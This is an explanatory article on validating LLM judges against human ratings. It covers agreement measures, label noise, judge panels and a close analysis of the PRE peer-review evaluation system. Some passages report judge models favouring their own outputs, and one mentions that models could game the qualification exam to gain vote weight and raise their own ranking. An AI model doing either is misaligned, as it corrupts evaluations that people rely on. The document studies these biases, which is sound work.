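# Testing LLM judges against human ratings and weighting their votes by the result

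## LLM judges, human ratings and measures of agreement

An LLM judge is a large language model that rates or compares pieces of text, usually text written by other language models. The models whose answers it judges are called the evaluated models. A chatbot can produce thousands of answers that no simple program can mark right or wrong. Developers use LLM judges to grade them because human graders are slower and much more expensive.

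LLM judges vary considerably in quality, and one way to decide which to trust is to test them first. Each candidate takes a qualification exam, a set of items that people have already judged, and its score measures how closely its verdicts match the human ones. Candidates that pass join a panel. The organisers combine the panel's ratings into one result and may give more weight to the better scorers. The procedure depends on the human labels and the measure of agreement with them, and both are less reliable than they seem.

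### Scoring one output, or comparing two

In pointwise judging, the judge reads a single output and gives it a score. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each rate 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and set the ratings against the average human rating for the same paper. All three models gave accepted papers higher ratings than rejected ones. None of them separated the papers that earned a talk from those that got only a poster, although the human ratings did. (The humans had a head start, since reviewers' ratings feed into the conference's decisions.)

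In pairwise judging, the judge reads two outputs for the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two chatbots explain what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, and are then asked to name three ways this affects daily life. One chatbot mostly repeated its first answer. The other discussed interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, as the judge, preferred the second chatbot's conversation.

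Pairwise judging can pick up small differences that a score out of ten would miss, but it gets expensive, because ten models make 45 pairs on every question. The order of the two answers can also change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped their positions, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Their remedy was to ask twice and count a win only if the same answer won in both positions. Pointwise scores avoid both problems but are less stable when the judge model changes. In practice, the choice depends on the use. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes pairwise judging as central to collecting preferences, and pointwise scoring as suited to work where the number itself matters, such as marking a student's solution against a rubric.

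Either kind of judge can also mark against a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a small set of mathematics questions, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the numbers would differ with a current one.

### Why people supply the answer key, and why it is a poor one

Unlike a sum, a summary or a piece of advice usually has no correct answer independent of people's opinions. An LLM judge rating one is standing in for human readers, so the natural test is whether it gives the ratings they would.

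Human raters disagree with each other. In the first-turn data from Zheng and colleagues, two people comparing the same pair of answers chose the same one 81% of the time, excluding ties, where chance would give 50%. GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time. This is only weak evidence that GPT-4 is better than people at judging what people like. Suppose each person independently picks the majority's favourite 89% of the time. Two people then agree when both pick it or both miss it, which happens about 80% of the time, close to the real figure. A judge that always picked the favourite would agree with a random person 89% of the time. So a judge can beat the human–human figure just by being less erratic than one individual, and still fall short of the majority view.

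An exam for LLM judges normally needs one correct label per item, so its makers take a majority vote, a median or an average of several people's ratings. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines the disagreement this pooling hides in three software-engineering datasets. In one of them, six volunteers rated 400 commit messages (the short notes programmers attach to a change in code) from 0 to 4 on how well each explained the reason for the change. All six gave the same score on only 21% of the messages. On half of them, the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart. When raters disagree this much, it is hard to justify treating their median score as the correct answer.

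Pooling human ratings also gives the judge an advantage, because it is compared with a median that smooths out noise, while each human is compared with individual, noisier ratings. On those messages, GPT-4's agreement with the median score was 0.75, against 0.69 for the human raters among themselves, on a scale where 1 is perfect (Krippendorff's alpha, defined below). When He and colleagues instead compared each rater with the median of the other five, the human figure rose to 0.78, slightly above GPT-4's.

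A similar effect appears when a judge is tested only on items that people disagree about. On the most contested code summaries, GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat the human baseline by 0.43. The researchers then put a held-out human in the judge's place and used the other two raters' disagreement to select the contested summaries. That human also seemed to beat the baseline, by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python. Choosing items because the raters disagree lowers the raters' measured agreement, so anyone outside the group looks good by comparison.

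The newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 still scored below the held-out-human baseline in each of the nine full-dataset comparisons. He and colleagues reused the original studies' prompts word for word, so prompts written for the newer models might narrow the gap. The gap is smaller in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark in which annotators checked whether chatbot responses violated a rubric. The judge matched people on 86.7% of labels, and people matched each other on 88.9%. A yes-or-no question about a specific violation probably leaves less room for taste than a five-point scale for code readability.

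If 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third, the usual scoring gives a judge the same mark for picking the second as for picking the third. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) instead compare judges with the full distribution of human labels, arguing that disagreement among people is not necessarily noise to remove. Most exams use a single label because it is far easier to score.

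### Measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items to which the judge and the human give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it can be badly misleading when one label is much more common than the other.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write Po for the observed agreement and Pe for the agreement expected if the two raters had handed out their labels independently of each other, each keeping the same overall mix of labels. Then

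κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

so that 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and negative values are worse than chance. Take an invented exam of 100 answers, of which people called 80 acceptable and 20 unacceptable, and two judges:

| Human label | Judge's label | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Acceptable | 78 | 66 |
| Acceptable | Unacceptable | 2 | 14 |
| Unacceptable | Acceptable | 18 | 6 |
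| Unacceptable | Unacceptable | 2 | 14 |
| **Percent agreement** | | **80%** | **80%** |
| Agreement expected by chance | | 77.6% | 63.2% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | | **0.11** | **0.46** |

Judge A approves 96 answers out of 100. Chance agreement is therefore 0.80 × 0.96 for the acceptable answers plus 0.20 × 0.04 for the rest, or 0.776, and the judge's 80% is barely above it. A judge that approved every answer would also score 80%, with a kappa of zero. Judge A rejected 2 of the 20 bad answers, while Judge B rejected 14 of them but also rejected 14 good ones.

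In real data, raw agreement can be higher than kappa. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) reports agreement with humans as high as 79% for older models, while kappa between humans and models ranged from 0.34 to 0.44. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, includes a study with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59.

Kappa depends on the mix of items as well as on the judge. A judge that is right 90% of the time on good answers and 90% of the time on bad ones has a kappa of 0.80 on an exam with equal numbers of each. On an exam where 95% of the answers are good, the same judge has a kappa of 0.43. Comparing kappas from two different exams is therefore risky, and so is relying on the popular verbal labels, under which 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial". Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who proposed those labels in 1977, based them on personal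 opinion.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, to missing ratings, and to scales where some disagreements are worse than others. It is

α = 1 − Do / De

where Do is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item and De is the average disagreement between ratings drawn from the whole pile regardless of item. What counts as disagreement depends on the scale. With plain categories, any mismatch counts the same. With numerical scores, the usual choice is the squared difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. Alpha suffers from lopsided data as well. On the 85 commit messages where all six raters gave the same score for the explanation, Claude Opus 4.8 had an alpha of −0.03, a result that He and colleagues put down to the skewed distribution of scores.

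Rank correlations measure whether the judge puts items in the same order as people do. Spearman's rho converts both sets of scores to ranks and computes the ordinary correlation between them. Kendall's tau compares the order of every pair of items. When there are no ties, it is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose people rank four models 1, 2, 3, 4 and the judge swaps the top two. Five of the six pairs are still in the same order, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, about 0.67, while rho is 0.80. Because the two measures can give different values for the same rankings, anyone comparing two studies should check which one each study used.

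A judge that marks every answer one point lower than a person does will have a perfect rank correlation with that person but never give the same score. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical judge that is slightly but consistently harsh, with a correlation of 0.95 and a kappa of 0.45. Constant harshness doesn't affect a ranking of models, because every model loses the same amount, but it can fail answers that a person would pass. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, reports correlations for the ordering, mean absolute error for the distance in grade points, and kappa for the pass/fail line, because a judge can do well on one measure and badly on another.

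### Why use a panel, and what has to be decided

The usual argument for using several judges is that any single judge has biases, including a tendency to favour its own writing. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues combined three small models from different companies, using a vote for right/wrong answers and an average for scores. On one question-answering dataset, the panel reached a kappa of 0.76 with human labels, against 0.63 for GPT-4 alone, and it was more than seven times cheaper to run. Concern about single-judge bias also motivated later work on juries, such as *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025).

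GPT-4 was a weak baseline there, though. The best single member of the panel, Claude 3 Haiku, scored 0.75 on that dataset, and on another it beat the panel by 0.873 to 0.867. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports a similar result for replies to users showing signs of psychosis. A majority vote of three judges had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, compared with 0.75 for Gemini alone and 0.68 and 0.56 for the other two. The panel therefore protected against picking a bad judge but did not improve on the best one.

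This is partly because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues estimate that, by one measure, a panel of 32 judges supplied only about two effective votes, or as much information as two independent judges would.

Anyone assembling a panel therefore has to decide which judges to admit and how much each vote counts. Admitting every judge brings in some that may be little better than guessing, but a strict pass mark can leave a panel of near-copies. Equal weights, meaning a simple average or majority vote, require no data. The main alternative is to base each judge's weight on its test score, for instance with the log-odds weight, which gives a judge that is right with probability p a vote worth log(p/(1−p)).

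The number of human labels required matters because labels are the expensive part, and saving on them was the reason for using judges. The organisers need some as calibration labels, to fit the weights or correct the panel's output. They have to keep others out of all fitting and selection, as held-out labels, to test whether the weights helped.

### Qualification tests before language models

People who run crowdsourcing projects faced similar decisions earlier. On sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, a requester pays many strangers small sums to label images or text, without knowing which workers are careful. Requesters commonly made workers pass a short qualification test before they could start. They also hid questions with known answers among the paid ones and dropped workers who got too many wrong, which caught those who had passed the test and then stopped trying. Requesters could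 also weight each worker's labels by that worker's record on the hidden questions.

Human annotators whose ratings are used to test LLM judges are still tested themselves. Han and colleagues' annotators first worked through a pilot of 350 tasks, all of which were checked, and had to reach 80% accuracy before starting the main annotation.

The analogy is imperfect because requesters could pick hidden questions whose answers nobody would dispute, such as whether a photo contains a dog, while LLM judges mostly handle questions on which people disagree. A candidate judge can therefore lose marks for siding with a sizeable minority of human raters. Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024) nevertheless applied the whole scheme to language models in *PRE*. They marked an exam against human labels, admitted the models that met a threshold, and weighted their votes by exam performance.

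## A qualification exam from start to finish: the PRE system

PRE (Peer Review Evaluator) copies the way academic journals choose papers. An editor recruits competent reviewers, the reviewers rate the submissions, and the editor decides based on their ratings. In PRE, language models both write and review the submissions, and a formula replaces the editor. Chu and colleagues at Tsinghua University released it in January 2024 and tried it on eleven models, from GPT-4 and Claude-1 down to small open models such as Alpaca-7b. All eleven are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest. The experiment is still useful because the researchers also ran PRE without its pass mark, without its unequal weights, and with neither.

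### The exam

The eleven models summarised BBC news articles from the XSum dataset in at most 64 words each. They also answered questions from NF-CATS, a collection from which the researchers had removed questions with a plain factual answer. The researchers drew 100 articles and 100 questions at random.

The PRE exam used summaries by GPT-3.5-turbo, FastChat-t5-3b and Alpaca-7b, chosen because they differed in quality. In the pairwise version, a candidate judge read an article and two of its summaries, then had to reply with only "one" or "two" to indicate the better summary. Human preferences served as the answer key.

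The exam presented each pair twice, once in each order. A candidate that always replies "one" is right in exactly one of the two orders, so it scores 50% however lopsided the pairs are. Chu and colleagues set the pass mark at 60% agreement, ten points above that score, but gave no reason for the figure.

There were also two pointwise versions. In one, the candidate scored each summary from 1 to 5, with a description of what each score meant. In the other, it scored each summary from 0 to 100 and was told only that higher was better. The researchers treated the higher-scored of two summaries as the candidate's preference. All three versions could therefore share one pass mark, though a model could pass one version and fail another.

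One clear benefit of the exam was showing that a model's reputation is a poor guide to its judging. FastChat-t5-3b ranked 25th out of 28 on a public chatbot leaderboard at the time, so anyone choosing judges from the leaderboard would have left it out. Claude-1 ranked second. But on pairs of news summaries, FastChat matched the human preference 69% of the time and Claude-1 67%.

### Turning the ratings into a result

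The judges that passed then rated all the models' outputs. In the pointwise formats, each judge gave 1,100 ratings per dataset (11 models times 100 items). Comparing every pair of outputs in both orders took 11,000 calls per judge.

Judges use rating scales differently, so PRE first standardises each judge's scores. It subtracts the judge's own average and divides by the judge's own standard deviation. It then takes a weighted average:

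R = (1/W) × Σ w × (r − μ) / σ, with w = log(p / (1 − p))

Here r is a judge's score for the output, μ and σ are that judge's mean and standard deviation, p is its exam score, and W is the sum of the weights. Each judge gets a log-odds weight, which in theory is the best choice if judges err independently.

Suppose two judges both give a summary 80 out of 100. The first judge's scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, so its 80 becomes +1. The second judge's scores average 85 with a standard deviation of 5, so its 80 becomes −1. If the first judge scored 75% on the exam and the second 62%, their weights are 1.10 and 0.49. The combined score is (1.10 − 0.49) / 1.59, or about +0.38. A plain average of the raw scores would not have shown that the two judges disagree.

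The pairwise version is simpler. Each judge votes for one of the two outputs, the vote counts for w, and the output with the larger total wins.

The released code lets users choose the weighting formula, which can be uniform, exponential, logarithmic or polynomial. Users can also draw the exam from a different task and score pointwise exams by exact match or mean squared error, whereas the experiment used agreement on pairs.

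### The human labels

Chu and colleagues bought their labels on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They could not afford to label everything, so they covered the outputs of seven of the eleven models. Five workers rated each output from 1 to 5 by how much they agreed with a statement about it. For summaries, the statement was that the text "adequately and briefly summarizes the core meaning" of the article. When two outputs for the same item tied, five workers compared them directly on a scale from −3 to 3. In total, the team collected 15,520 annotations for about $1,600, or roughly ten cents each.

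At that price the labels were noisy. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46 for the ratings and 0.30 for the direct comparisons, and both figures overstate the agreement because the researchers had already thrown out the highest and lowest label on each item. Seven models make 21 pairs per item, or 4,200 pairs over the two datasets, and 1,704 of them (about 41%) were ties that needed a direct comparison. The "correct" answer for those pairs therefore came from the workers' least consistent judgments. Their disagreement is understandable, since they had already rated the two outputs the same.

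### PRE against GPT-4 alone

GPT-4 was the strongest single judge on pairs, so the natural alternative to a panel was to use GPT-4 alone. The table shows the share of pairs on which each method agreed with the human preference.

| | Pairwise | Scores 1–5 | Scores 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **XSum** | | | |
| GPT-4 alone | 0.737 | 0.696 | 0.721 |
| PRE without GPT-4 | 0.733 | 0.724 | 0.733 |
| PRE | 0.744 | 0.733 | 0.739 |
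| **NF-CATS** | | | |
| GPT-4 alone | 0.782 | 0.633 | 0.680 |
| PRE without GPT-4 | 0.740 | 0.660 | 0.707 |
| PRE | 0.784 | 0.694 | 0.711 |

PRE had the best result in every column. In the pairwise format, its lead was tiny and not statistically significant on either dataset. With 2,100 labelled pairs per dataset, the lead amounts to about 16 more correct pairs on XSum and about 6 more on NF-CATS. The leads in the pointwise formats were larger, and all four were significant at the 1% level.

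I would be wrong to read the pointwise leads as pure gains in judgment, one might object, and ties are the reason.

A single judge using a five-point scale often gives two summaries the same score, and a tie cannot match the human preference, which always has a winner. The average of several judges' standardised scores hardly ever ties. This may explain the panel's lead, which shrank as the format left less room for ties. On XSum, the lead was 3.7 points with scores from 1 to 5, 1.8 points with scores from 0 to 100, and 0.7 points with direct comparisons. On NF-CATS, it fell from 6.1 to 3.1 to 0.3. The prompts differed in other ways too, so this is not proof, but someone who already had GPT-4 could have got most of the benefit by asking it for comparisons.

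The panel also does less well on rank correlation. With scores from 0 to 100 on NF-CATS, ChatGLM-Pro alone had a Spearman correlation of 0.389 with the human ratings, compared with 0.374 for PRE.

The panel without GPT-4 gives better evidence that combining judges helps. Its best single judge, ChatGLM-Pro, scored 0.695 on XSum pairs and 0.704 on NF-CATS pairs, and the panel beat it by almost four points on both. Combining several middling judges therefore improved on the best of them, but adding them to GPT-4, which was already well ahead, helped very little.

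Chen, Su and colleagues (2024), a group that overlaps with the PRE team, got similar results in *Auto-PRE*. They reused the XSum and NF-CATS labels, added a dialogue task, and ran PRE with seven judges. Averaged over the three tasks, PRE and GPT-4 alone were nearly tied on pairs (0.777 to 0.776), but PRE again had a clear lead with scores from 1 to 5 (0.710 to 0.665).

### Do judges favour their own work?

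One of the motives for PRE was the worry that a judge prefers its own writing. To measure this, Chu and colleagues defined a preference gap between two models i and j:

PG(i, j) = P_i(i beats j) − P_j(i beats j)

The first term is how often model i, acting as judge, prefers its own output to j's. The second is how often j prefers i's output to its own. If GPT-4 prefers its own output 80% of the time and its opponent prefers GPT-4's output 60% of the time, the gap between the two terms is 0.20. Without favouritism, the gaps should scatter around zero.

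They computed the gap on XSum for seven of the stronger models, which make 21 pairs. It was positive for 14 pairs in the pairwise format, 12 with scores from 1 to 5, and 16 with scores from 0 to 100. Their t-tests gave p-values of 0.038, 0.263 and 0.006 respectively, so the effect was significant in the pairwise and 0-to-100 formats. These p-values are probably too small, because each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the gaps are not independent.

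GPT-4 accounts for much of the pattern. Its gap was positive with all six other models in all three formats, and Chu and colleagues concluded that it was likely the most biased. Without GPT-4's pairs, the count of positive gaps drops to 8, 6 and 10 out of 15 in the three formats, which is not far from an even split.

However, the gap cannot show that GPT-4 rather than its rival is biased, because, barring ties, it is the same whichever model comes first. It can also be positive when neither model is biased. Suppose GPT-4's summaries are better than a rival's 80% of the time. A judge that picks the better summary with probability p will prefer GPT-4's summary 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) of the time. This figure is closer to 50% for a less accurate judge, so GPT-4 will seem to overrate its own summaries if it is the more accurate judge of the two.

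If we plug in the agreement rates on XSum pairs, GPT-4's judgments would give a win rate of 64%, Llama-2-70b-chat's 54%, and FastChat's 62%. That would account for all of the observed 0.10 gap between GPT-4 and Llama-2, but only about 0.03 of the 0.21 gap between GPT-4 and FastChat. So there probably was some favouritism, but less than the raw gaps suggest.

Human ratings of GPT-4's summaries would have helped to settle it, but GPT-4 was one of the four models whose outputs were not labelled. The missing labels also affect the comparison between PRE and GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 never judged its own work on a labelled pair, so any bias toward its own writing could not lower its score. The test may therefore have understated the value of a panel. Chu and colleagues say that PRE reduces the bias to some extent, but they do not report the preference gap for the panel as a whole.

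### Removing the pass mark and the weights

The researchers then varied the design on XSum. They lowered the pass mark to 55%, and then to zero so that every candidate got in. They also tried giving every judge the same weight. (A further variant replaced the human-marked exam with a consistency check that needs no labels. It beat having no exam but did worse than the original.)

None of the single changes made much difference. Performance dropped noticeably only when Chu and colleagues removed both the pass mark and the unequal weights, so that all eleven models had an equal vote. They took this to confirm that filtering is necessary, but PRE did fine without the pass mark as long as it kept the weights.

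The next table shows why either one was enough. It applies the log-odds formula to each model's agreement on XSum pairs, using full-test figures because the exam scores are unpublished.

| Judge | Agreement | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.737 | 1.03 |
| ChatGLM-Pro | 0.695 | 0.82 |
| FastChat-t5-3b | 0.692 | 0.81 |
| Claude-1 | 0.673 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.647 | 0.61 |
| Baichuan-2-13b | 0.606 | 0.43 |
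| Llama-2-70b-chat | 0.572 | 0.29 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 0.562 | 0.25 |
| Alpaca-7b | 0.506 | 0.02 |
| RWKV-4-Raven-7B | 0.497 | −0.01 |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.495 | −0.02 |

A pass mark of 60% keeps the top six judges. Their weights add up to 4.42, and the two heaviest add up to 1.85, so no two judges can outvote the other four. Weighting can therefore change the result only when the panel splits three against three, which helps explain why equal weights did about as well.

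Without the pass mark, the bottom five judges would also vote, but their weights would add up to only about 11% of the total, and three of them would have almost no vote. The weights alone would therefore limit the influence of weak judges, as the pass mark was meant to do. With equal votes, the same five judges would hold 45% of the vote, even though three of them do no better than chance.

The ablation is good evidence that weak judges shouldn't have a full vote, but it doesn't show that weighting improves a panel that has already been through an exam. If anything, it suggests that weighting makes such a panel worse. Weights could still help on other panels, because the six judges that passed this exam were fairly similar. A judge that is right 95% of the time has a log-odds weight of 2.94, enough to outvote four judges that are right 65% of the time, but no panel in this experiment had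 a gap that large. The evidence is also thin, since it comes from one dataset and a bar chart with no figures.

Relying on the weights alone also causes problems when a model does badly on the exam. With scores from 1 to 5 on XSum, Alpaca-7b agreed with people on 32% of pairs and RWKV on none, mainly because their replies often contained no usable score. Alpaca's 32% gives it a weight of −0.73, so the formula would count its ratings in reverse, as though it reliably preferred the worse summary. RWKV's zero gives it a weight of minus infinity. A pass mark removes such models before the weights are calculated. Chu and colleagues don't explain how they handled these models in the version without a pass mark.

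Chen and colleagues found that the effect of filtering depended heavily on the task. In pairwise comparisons, the human-marked exam improved the panel by 0.2 points for summaries, 2.6 for questions and 6.7 for dialogue. With scores from 1 to 5, it made no difference for dialogue. Their main comparison has no version that keeps the pass mark but gives the remaining judges equal votes, so it doesn't measure what the weights add.

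### Overlap between the exam and the test

If exam items reappear in the final test, the lucky answers that helped a judge qualify and gave it a heavier vote also raise the panel's measured accuracy. Chu and colleagues bought a single set of labels, then used a small subset as the exam's answer key and the set as the gold standard for the final test. They don't describe removing the exam items from the set or say how many there were.

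The three models that supplied exam answers form only 3 of the 21 labelled model pairs, so at most one test pair in seven could also have been an exam pair. That overlap is unlikely to explain leads of four or six points in the pointwise formats. It could explain the pairwise leads, which are only 16 and 6 pairs out of 2,100, because as many as 300 of the 2,100 could have appeared in the exam.

With scores from 1 to 5 on NF-CATS, the exam must also have passed at least one judge that fell below the 60% pass mark on the full test. Only ChatGLM-Pro and GPT-4 were above 60% on the full test. If they had been the only judges to pass the exam, PRE without GPT-4 would have had the same score as ChatGLM-Pro alone, but it scored 0.660 against ChatGLM-Pro's 0.649.

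The three models that supplied the exam answers were also candidates, so each judged its own work in two of the three exam pairs for each article. GPT-3.5-turbo ranked far above the other two on the leaderboard. If its summaries were usually the best, it could have raised its exam score just by preferring them, a bias that PRE was meant to guard against. Alpaca-7b would have lost marks for the same bias.

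All eleven models were also competing in the final ranking, which gives their developers a reason to game the exam. Chu and colleagues considered this a minor concern, arguing that training on the exam questions might make a model a reviewer but would not improve its answers. A version of the paper prepared for conference review, *Automatic Large Language Model Evaluation via Peer Review*, warns that models could "cheat" to increase their weight. The warning seems right, because a model that favours its own answers could use a heavier vote to raise its ranking without writing better ones.

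## Choosing the exam's items, human raters and scoring measure

PRE's exam used summaries from models of clearly different quality, which is enough to screen out very poor judges. It is a much weaker test of whether a judge can choose between two good summaries, a harder task that matters more as the evaluated models improve.

### Items

The simplest way to get realistic items is to draw them at random from the work the judge will do. A company that wants to grade replies to its customers should use its own customers' questions, answered by the models it is considering. But a random sample will include few of the rare cases that matter. If 3% of summaries contain a serious factual error, a random exam of 200 summaries will have about six of them, and a judge that misses all six loses only three percentage points.

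Organisers can avoid this by dividing the workload into groups and drawing a set number of items from each. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when a user disagrees with them, drew 320 responses this way for an expert to label. The sample covered different models, tasks, subjects, and types and strengths of disagreement. Organisers also need to draw a set number of items for each criterion, because a judge that is good at detecting clumsy prose may be bad at detecting invented facts.

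The difficulty of the items can change the result even more. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score several answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. When the answers were of similar quality, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. Adding one deliberately bad answer per prompt raised the correlation to 0.82, although the judge had not improved. It scored the bad answer below a normal one 98% of the time, but still ordered two similar answers correctly only 68% of the time, ignoring ties.

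An exam should therefore include plenty of close calls between good outputs, though this can distort the overall scores. Suppose close calls make up 20% of the real workload but half of the exam. Judge C gets 84% of ordinary pairs and 62% of close calls right, while Judge D gets 88% and 54%. Judge C scores higher on the exam, 73% to 71%, but Judge D would score higher on the real workload, 81% to 80%. The organisers can correct for this by weighting the score for each group by its share of the real workload. One way to find close calls is to pair outputs from models of about equal quality. The organisers should avoid choosing items because the exam's own raters disagreed on them, since He and colleagues showed that this makes judges look better than people.

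In pairwise exams, organisers can easily balance the order of the two answers by showing each judge every pair in both orders. Length is harder to balance, because they learn which answer people preferred only after paying for the labels. Judges tend to favour longer answers, and if people also preferred the longer answer in most of the exam's pairs, a judge could score well just by picking the longer one. Organisers can pay for labels on some spare pairs and drop the surplus in which the longer answer won, or they can report a separate score for the pairs in which the shorter answer won.

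### Raters

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) distinguishes between tasks that have a correct answer and tasks where people's preferences are the standard. Whether a summary contradicts its article is mostly a factual question, so human ratings are only a proxy for the true answer. The organisers should get the true answer where they can, even if only for a sample of items, and expert checkers are worth paying for. If the question is which summary readers prefer, the best raters are ordinary readers, and a professional editor could be a poor substitute.

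Experts can be very expensive. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses a figure of $500 an hour for specialist medical labelling, so a five-minute label costs about $42. This expense can tempt researchers to use only one expert.

The chatbot study shows why a second one is useful. One of its labels sorted what happened to the chatbot's original claim into four categories. The judge's kappa with the first expert was 0.52, and the two experts' kappa with each other was 0.54, so the researchers suggested that much of the difficulty came from the fine distinctions between categories. But on responses where both experts agreed, the judge matched them only 45% of the time, compared with 84% to 96% for the study's other labels, so the experts' disagreement clearly didn't explain all of the judge's errors. When the researchers merged the four categories into two, based on whether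 the chatbot kept or dropped its claim, the match rose to 85%.

With a fixed budget, using more raters per item means using fewer items. Suppose the organisers can afford 600 labels to compare two judges that pick the truly preferred answer 90% and 80% of the time, and each human rater picks it 80% of the time. If one person labels each of 600 items, the raters' mistakes lower the judges' scores to 74% and 68%. If three people label each of 200 items and the majority wins, the scores are 82% and 74%. The gap grows from six points to eight, but the random error grows by about 73% because there are a third as many items. One rater per item is therefore better for finding out which judge is best, provided the raters' mistakes are unrelated to the judges'. However, the resulting scores are poor estimates of a judge's accuracy, since a judge that is right 90% of the time scores 74%.

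Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion with real ratings in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. They had professional translators rate machine translations of 181 documents, with three raters for each translation. They drew many smaller studies from these ratings and checked whether the significant differences in one study held up in another. For a given number of ratings, they recommend one rater per translation and as many documents as possible. They also strongly recommend that the same person rate every system's version of a document, so that a harsh rater is equally harsh on all of them.

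They aimed to rank translation systems, though, and rankings based on individual documents were much noisier. The average Kendall's tau between two raters' rankings of the systems was 0.29 on a single English–Chinese document and 0.85 over all the documents they shared. An exam that scores judges on each item needs more reliable labels than one that scores only their final ranking of models.

The advice changes again if the exam compares judges with the full spread of human opinion. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated contests between two models using rating patterns from five human-rated datasets. They varied the total number of labels from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500. For every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough for a reliable comparison on at least one measure, and the reliable design with the fewest labels almost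 always had more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend using more items to test agreement with the majority and more raters per item to capture the range of opinion.

A thousand labels may be too few to distinguish two judges of nearly equal quality. In an earlier simulation, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that even 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters each to separate two models by mean absolute error. Raters also have habits that carry over from one item to the next. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for these habits, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 on a dataset of toxic comments.

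### When more than one rating is reasonable

More raters won't help if the question makes people leave out part of their opinion. A comment may be insulting if the writer was serious and harmless if it was a joke. A rater who has to choose between "toxic" and "not toxic" will pick one, even if both seem reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy and argue that it can lead organisers to choose the wrong judge.

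Suppose raters must choose one label for a comment, and 40% choose "toxic". Those 40% may find it plainly toxic while the rest find it plainly harmless, or everyone could see both readings and 40% pick "toxic". A moderator who deletes any comment that most raters think could reasonably be called toxic would keep this one in the first case and delete it in the second, but the forced choices are the same in both. Guerdan and colleagues prove that infinitely many sets of underlying opinions can fit the same forced choices unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several answers seem right.

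Eight commercial models rated items from 11 tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Each model rated each item ten times by choosing one answer and ten times by marking every answer it judged reasonable. The models resolved doubtful cases very differently. When a model chose the unfavourable answer on the fluency of summaries, the estimated chance that it would also mark the favourable one as reasonable ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across models.

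The researchers then picked the judge that agreed best with people's forced choices and measured how well it filtered out bad content and estimated how common a property was. In the toxicity task, forced choices ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh out of eight. By the fuller ratings, Mistral Small was the best judge, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's, which was among the worst results. On one of the language-inference tasks, though, the usual method picked the right judge.

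The main weakness is that the researchers had only people's forced choices, with no human ratings that marked every reasonable answer. They simulated those fuller ratings by assuming that people resolve doubtful cases somewhere within the range they had measured for the models. The 30% is therefore an estimate of how badly selection can go wrong under that assumption.

The problem takes fairly little work to fix. Organisers can add an option such as "maybe" or "tie" and tell raters exactly when to use it. If they have already collected forced-choice ratings, they can collect both kinds of rating on a small subset of items and use those to correct the rest. In the simulations, 100 such items worked almost as well as fuller ratings for every item.

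### Matching the measure to the use

Suppose a judge reads 100 answers, of which 20 are bad, and rejects 14 of the bad ones and 6 of the good ones. Its 20% rejection rate matches how often the model gives bad answers, because the two kinds of mistake cancel. The judge would therefore get a perfect score on an exam that checked only the overall rejection rate, even though using it as a filter would let six bad answers through and throw away six good ones.

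Landesberg's study examines another common use, called best-of-N. A model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge scores them, and the user sees only the winner. To measure how much the judge helps, Landesberg calculates

Recovery = (Q_judge − Q_random) / (Q_best − Q_random)

where Q is the average quality of the answers that the judge picks, that random choice picks, or that a perfect judge would pick. Recovery is 0% for a judge no better than chance and 100% for a perfect one. Quality here means the reference scores that came with the dataset, which Landesberg treats as an imperfect proxy.

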